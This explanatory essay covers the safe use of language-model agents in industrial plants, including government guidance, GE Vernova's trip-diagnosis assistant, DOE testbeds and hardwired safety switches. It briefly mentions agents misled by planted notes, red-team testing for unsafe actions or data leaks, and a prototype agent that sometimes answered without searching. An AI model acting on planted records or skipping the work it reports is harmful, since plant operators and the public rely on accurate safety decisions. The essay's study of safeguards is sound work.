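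Equipment can become dangerous after it has stopped. In 2002, workers at a chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, believed a distillation column was isolated and on standby, but steam was leaking through closed valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical left inside. The column exploded five weeks after the shutdown and injured three people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* describes a refinery unit that lost power in 1998. Restoring steam production took 12 hours, and by then tarry oil had begun to solidify in the pipes, so operators could not inject steam by the normal route.

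An emergency stop may also leave valves in different positions than a planned stop would. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) therefore calls for a broad readiness review before any restart. An agent that consulted only the normal shutdown procedure could assume the wrong valve positions.

Some researchers want agents to help avoid shutdowns. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe agents that propose how to move a faulty plant to a safe operating mode while it keeps running. A separate validator first checks each proposal using either rules or a simulation. This check is necessary because an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a step that brings on a protective shutdown sooner (*OperAItor*, 2026).

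### What governments advise

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies warn that language models can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that the models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems. Under this advice, an agent could report the conflict at the tank and suggest a measurement, but should not decide whether the tank is safe to fill.

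The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A safety threshold or a reading from another sensor can prompt that person to intervene. The agencies also want staff to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

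If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies tell operators to set performance and safety thresholds for that switch and to write incident plans that include ways to bypass or replace the AI. This is better advice for a plant than the default in the Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance on agents in ordinary IT systems, which is to stop and escalate when uncertain. In a plant, stopping should mean that the agent gives no more commands while the ordinary controllers keep running.

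If a plant follows the recommendation to push data out, an agent outside its network has no permanent path back in and may be unable to request a fresh reading when records conflict. The agent may also receive only summaries, which the December 2025 guidance permits, and these may lack the individual flow and level readings needed to calculate a balance. A plant that uses one-way transfer should therefore export the readings for cross-checks in advance, or have someone inside ready to take a measurement.

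### A smaller job for the model

GE Vernova's assistant helps engineers at two gas power plants trace the causes of a trip, an automatic protective shutdown, through the plant's control logic. The language model has a limited role in it. Fu and Gabriel report that the company first built two prototypes that relied more heavily on AI models.

In the first, an image-reading model extracted the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF. The results from individual pages looked plausible, but only 51% of the connections it extracted from the full document were correct. Many pages were not diagrams, and because the model read one page at a time, it missed connections that continued on another. Controls engineers then told the team that the original design software could export the same logic as structured data. Loading that export took less than ten seconds for one controller.

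The experience suggests looking for the original data before asking a model to reconstruct it. For the tank, this would mean reading the level from the historian, with its timestamp and quality flag, instead of from a chart in a monthly report.

The second prototype let a language model plan its own searches. Engineers needed only eight kinds of search, so GE Vernova wrote a fixed program for each. In a test of 40 questions, each run three times, the average correctness score rose from 85% to 94% and the median response time fell from 14.2 to 4.8 seconds. The fixed programs also retrieved the same items every time. The earlier agent's results varied between runs, and it occasionally answered without searching. Another language model graded the answers, and all the questions concerned the logic around one alarm, so the scores are more useful for comparing the designs than for predicting accuracy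 at a plant.

In the final design, the model classifies questions that simple rules don't recognize and explains the retrieved evidence, but it can't alter the evidence shown to the engineer. The system rejects requests that don't fit its eight types. If a name matches several components, it prompts the engineer to choose one.

These restrictions make retrieval more reliable but can't correct a false measurement. Fu and Gabriel replayed a trip from October 2025 in which the command to a valve fell from 100 to 40 while its reported position stayed near 97. They reasonably concluded that the valve had not moved, but a stuck position sensor would leave the same record, so a related flow or pressure reading would help confirm their conclusion. Fu and Gabriel have no data on whether the assistant has made operators faster or the plants more available.

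### Testing agents before they act

Operators can use simulations to test how an agent handles conflicting records. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the Mjölnir platform in April. Users upload an AI model and measure how it behaves under attack, including whether it acts unsafely or reveals sensitive data.

In July, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced an extension called Stormbreaker for language models and agents in power systems and other industrial settings. It offers two main kinds of test. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the setup, such as the prompt, tools or environment, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario harder until the model fails.

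Both would suit the tank problem. A tester could remove the pressure gauge from the agent's tools and see whether it still questions the level, or shrink the gap in the balance until the agent stops noticing it. The announcement includes no test results. Any results would apply only to similar situations, a limit that *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* stresses for pre-deployment tests.

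Such tests are most needed for agents that can act. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that manage computer networks and IT services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data or help with diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or run unattended. They argue that an agent with more authority needs stronger evidence, independently enforced safeguards and a way to undo its actions.

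### Safety systems that do not read the historian

A separate safety system can limit the damage if all these checks fail. For example, a float switch at 3.7 metres in the tank could be wired directly to the inlet pump's power supply. If the agent acts on the false level and starts filling the tank from 3.3 metres, the switch stops the pump after the water has risen 40 centimetres. The switch responds to the actual water level, so a false entry in the historian or a planted note can't affect it.

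Speed is another reason for keeping this function separate. The control logic in a gas turbine typically repeats every few tens of milliseconds and can start a protective trip without waiting for a person or a language model. Even GE Vernova's faster assistant took several seconds to answer a question.

A separate switch can still depend on false records. If an engineer takes the tank's height from a wrong entry in the equipment register, the switch may be installed too high. If a technician closes a work order without repairing the switch, as happened with the alarm at Texas City, people may wrongly assume it works. Raising the water to the switch under supervision is a much better test than reading its maintenance history. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warns against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup or shutdown, so an agent should not be able to disable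 the switch because a record describes it as faulty.

The switch also protects against only one hazard, so it would not respond to a wrong dose of chlorine. If it trips often, the repeated sudden stops could create hazards elsewhere in the plant.

### The cost of caution

An hourly balance on one tank would produce about 24 false alarms a year, so a plant with 50 similar tanks would get about 1,200, or more than three a day. If five records a year were false, only about one alarm in 240 would point to a false record. Operators would probably learn to ignore the alarms, as staff at THORP had reason to distrust their sump gauge. The plant could instead calculate the balances every hour but alert someone to a failed balance only when a risky action depends on it. With two such actions a day, each relying on one balance, there would be about two false alarms a year.

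Caution also reduces output, as Xia found with both the independent gate and the Claude models. Allowing part of a request, such as half a metre of water instead of a whole one, recovers some of the lost output. But a plant under pressure to produce may still loosen its limits until they catch little.

A screen that shows only "Level 2.48 m. Approve filling?" gives operators no reason to refuse and can encourage them to approve requests by habit. A more useful screen would also show that the flow meters imply a level of 3.3 metres and that, if they are right, filling would make the tank overflow. For serious actions, the operator could take an independent reading before seeing the agent's recommendation. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual control skills, so plants also need to give operators regular practice.

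Many plants have too few meters, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Without a meter on the tank's outlet, the balance could not have exposed the conflict, and a small utility may have nobody nearby to measure the level at night. A permanent second sensor may be worth buying where a false reading could hurt someone. Elsewhere, the agent can still draft work orders or suggest when to inspect the tank, but it should not fill the tank based on a single level reading that nobody can check.
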